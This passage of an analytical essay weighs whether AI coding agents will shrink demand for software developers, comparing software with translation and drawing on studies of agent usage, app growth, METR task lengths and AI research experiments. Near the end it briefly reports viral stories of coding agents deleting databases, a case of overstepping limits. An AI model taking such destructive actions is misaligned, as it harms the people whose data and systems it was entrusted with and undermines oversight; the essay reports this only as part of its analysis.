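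A developer may ask for three versions of some code and keep one, so discarded code doesn't necessarily mean failure. How people responded to the agent is better evidence of human involvement. Users of Claude Code interrupted it, corrected it or reported a fault on half of their prompts. Yet the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code rose from under 20 per cent in February to over 50 per cent in recent months. Baumann and colleagues call this "vibe coding", though Narayanan and Kapoor reserve the term for people who don't review the result. A developer who reads every line but types none of it would be a vibe coder only under Baumann and colleagues' definition.

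### Do people buy more software when it gets cheaper?

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that demand for software is highly elastic and that developers will remain necessary, so cheaper software will create more work for them. They contrast software with food, where mechanisation reduced the number of farm workers because people can eat only so much. The amount of software in the world has grown a millionfold, and the number of programmers has grown from almost none to millions.

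The history is encouraging, but we can't infer the elasticity of demand for software from it, because much of the growth came from changes other than cheaper programming. Over the same decades, computers became much cheaper and more powerful, and the internet gave people new reasons to use them.

The two halves of their argument are also in some tension. If people still have to do the deciding and delivering, software can't become much cheaper, so buyers have less reason to order more of it. Suppose coding takes 30 per cent of the labour in a project, AI removes all of it and the price falls by the same percentage. Demand for developers would then rise by about 20 per cent if the elasticity of demand for software is 1.5, and fall by about 16 per cent if it is 0.5, neither of which is a boom or a collapse. A much bigger increase in demand would require AI to take over much of the deciding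 and delivering as well, and developers would then lose the protection those tasks give them.

Recent data show that people are making more software, but not that they are using more of it. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. The total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months, a rough measure of use, stayed about the same. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79 to 86 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that consumer apps compete for limited attention, while businesses still have countless processes that software could improve. They may well be right, but the study's data don't cover business software.

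The limited evidence on business buyers is mixed. In a 2026 McKinsey survey that Malo and colleagues cite, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had passed up at least one software purchase because coding agents let it build what it needed. This could be good for developers if companies hire them to build and maintain the replacements, but existing staff might instead build a rough version, and the software company would lose a customer. Among programmers who build software for their own organisations, only 18.6 per cent said they were replacing a paid product. Most were writing small scripts or internal tools, many of which nobody would have paid for before.

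Translation shows that this sort of growth need not create demand for workers, because machines can do the extra work without them. AI now translates a trillion words a month, according to the headline of Colliander's article. If a professional translates 50,000 words a month, that volume would take 20 million full-time translators, several times the number in even China's very broad count. Almost none of this text would have become paid work, because people translate a menu or a forum post only when it is free. Meanwhile, Burn-Murdoch reports that new translation projects on major freelance websites fell by almost half in the two years after ChatGPT's release.

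The one-off utilities that people now make with AI could be like machine-translated menus, which add to the amount of translation without creating work for translators. Narayanan and Kapoor cite these utilities as a sign that demand for software has no limit in sight, but an accountant who makes one in ten minutes doesn't need a developer. Developers benefit only if enough of these tools become important to a business and then need someone to secure them, connect them to other systems and keep them running.

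### What coding agents can do in late 2026

People who expect the difference to disappear can point to how quickly the tools are improving. The evaluation group METR measures a model's coding ability by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate, where length is how long the task takes a human. Malo and colleagues calculate that this length has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. It reached about 17 hours for a model released in April 2026, though METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. At an 80 per cent success rate, the same model managed tasks of about three hours.

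Newer models exceed what that measure can capture. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Malo and colleagues list scores between 86 and 92 per cent for nine recent models on a test in which agents build a web application from a short description. The scores are averages across individual functions, so an application can score well and still have a broken checkout page. According to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86 of 100 tasks when given up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs.

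Agents and contributors on Craft, an open-source attempt to recreate 12 products including Photoshop, Word and Excel, produced more than 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days of public development. At least 61 per cent of the commits credit an AI. The task was closer to translation than most software work is, because the existing products already showed what the copies should do. Yet Malo and colleagues report that the applications were rated only about 50 per cent ready for real work in the project's own plans.

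Developers could lose much of their checking work, as post-editors are losing theirs while some translation agencies drop the human check. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that most people he meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI, and increasingly also use it to write tests and check the code. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some of the remaining bottlenecks are technical and mechanical tasks that people do because AI isn't good at them. Those bottlenecks should disappear as AI improves.

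There are already signs that they are moving. Demirer and colleagues used the autocomplete results to predict how newer agents would affect later stages of the work. Agents that work alongside developers produced far more commits and pull requests than predicted, and their advantage grew after Anthropic released a better model in late 2025.

Human checking might become unnecessary sooner in software than in translation, because a computer can sometimes prove that code is correct. This technique, called formal verification, has been too laborious for most programs. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took experts about 20 person-years. If AI could write such proofs with little human effort, companies could verify much more of their code. A translation can't be proved correct in this way, because nobody can write a complete formal definition of a good translation.

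A proof covers only the property someone chose to state. It might guarantee that a payroll program never crashes with a memory error, but the program could still pay everyone the wrong overtime rate because the manager described the rule badly. So proofs could remove a lot of the technical checking, but someone would still need to find out what the client wants. Proofs would also make it safer to let an agent work unsupervised, which would hurt developers whose main job is to look for bugs.

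The evidence on whether AI can take over decisions comes mostly from AI research, where companies have the strongest incentive to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) had AI models and 24 human experts choose experiments for eight research problems. A separate coding agent ran the experiments, and the study compared each model with the best expert on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took the expert 40. The margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37 times, so the model was probably better than the experts, but it is unclear by how much. It also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

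Epoch AI, a research group, got a much less impressive result in the same month. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing.

The tests differ mainly in how much the model had to come up with. Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and a clear score, so a model could keep trying changes and checking their effect on the score. Epoch AI's models also had a measurable goal, but they needed a new idea to reach it. Deciding what software to build is often harder still, because there may be no score until customers have used the product for months. Tuning a slow database is much like the first test, unlike working out why a hospital's nurses avoid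 its new software.

Anthropic has made the stronger claim that people now make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its own research, The Decoder reports. This percentage gives equal weight to choosing a file format and choosing a product, so people might still be making most of the decisions that matter. But if a few people can make those decisions while agents make hundreds of smaller ones, the company may need fewer people.

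### Can people choose to stay accountable?

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that society can require people to answer for important software, through professional norms, liability law and regulation, even if AI becomes good enough to work alone. They think such barriers are already largely in place and could be strengthened. Some courts have made the same choice on a small scale by accepting only translations signed by a qualified person. That rule has protected legal translators better than the quality of their work alone has protected other translators.

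But most buyers of translation never made that choice. No law requires a human translator for a hotel's website, and the hotel saves money immediately by going without one. Much routine software is in the same position. A candle shop may reasonably accept the risk of an occasional broken page, whereas a hospital or bank that releases unchecked code risks lawsuits and fines.

Accountability also doesn't require many people. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the future developer to a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the heavy lifting. Crane operators have secure work, but a building site needs far fewer people to lift things than it did before cranes. *Citizens Build, Agents Execute, Experts Govern*, an essay by a writer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, similarly argues that good engineering judgement is now the scarce skill. The essay is meant to reassure experts,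 whose services the consultancy sells. But a world in which ordinary staff build software, agents do the work and a few experts supervise would fit the pattern quite well.

It is not known how much supervision companies actually maintain. Narayanan and Kapoor treat the viral stories about agents deleting databases as exceptions that attract attention because they are rare, but the public hears only about failures that someone notices and reports. They acknowledge that the lack of data on poorly supervised AI in high-stakes work is one of the most critical gaps in the evidence.

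The most important evidence that the difference won't last would be companies running substantial products for a year or two with far fewer engineers per product, while releasing improvements just as often and having no more failures. A fall in the number of engineers alone wouldn't be enough, because a company can neglect maintenance for a while before customers notice. The human bottleneck would also appear to be disappearing if an updated version of Demirer and colleagues' study showed releases rising almost as fast as code, or if insurers and regulators accepted automated proofs in place of human review.

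The opposite view would look weaker if agents became reliable at projects lasting weeks and, two years later, companies still employed about as many engineers for each product. It would also look weaker if companies that had dropped human review brought it back after expensive failures. The evidence against it would be especially strong if contractors who build simple websites kept both their rates and their volume of work, because the differences between software and translation protect them least.
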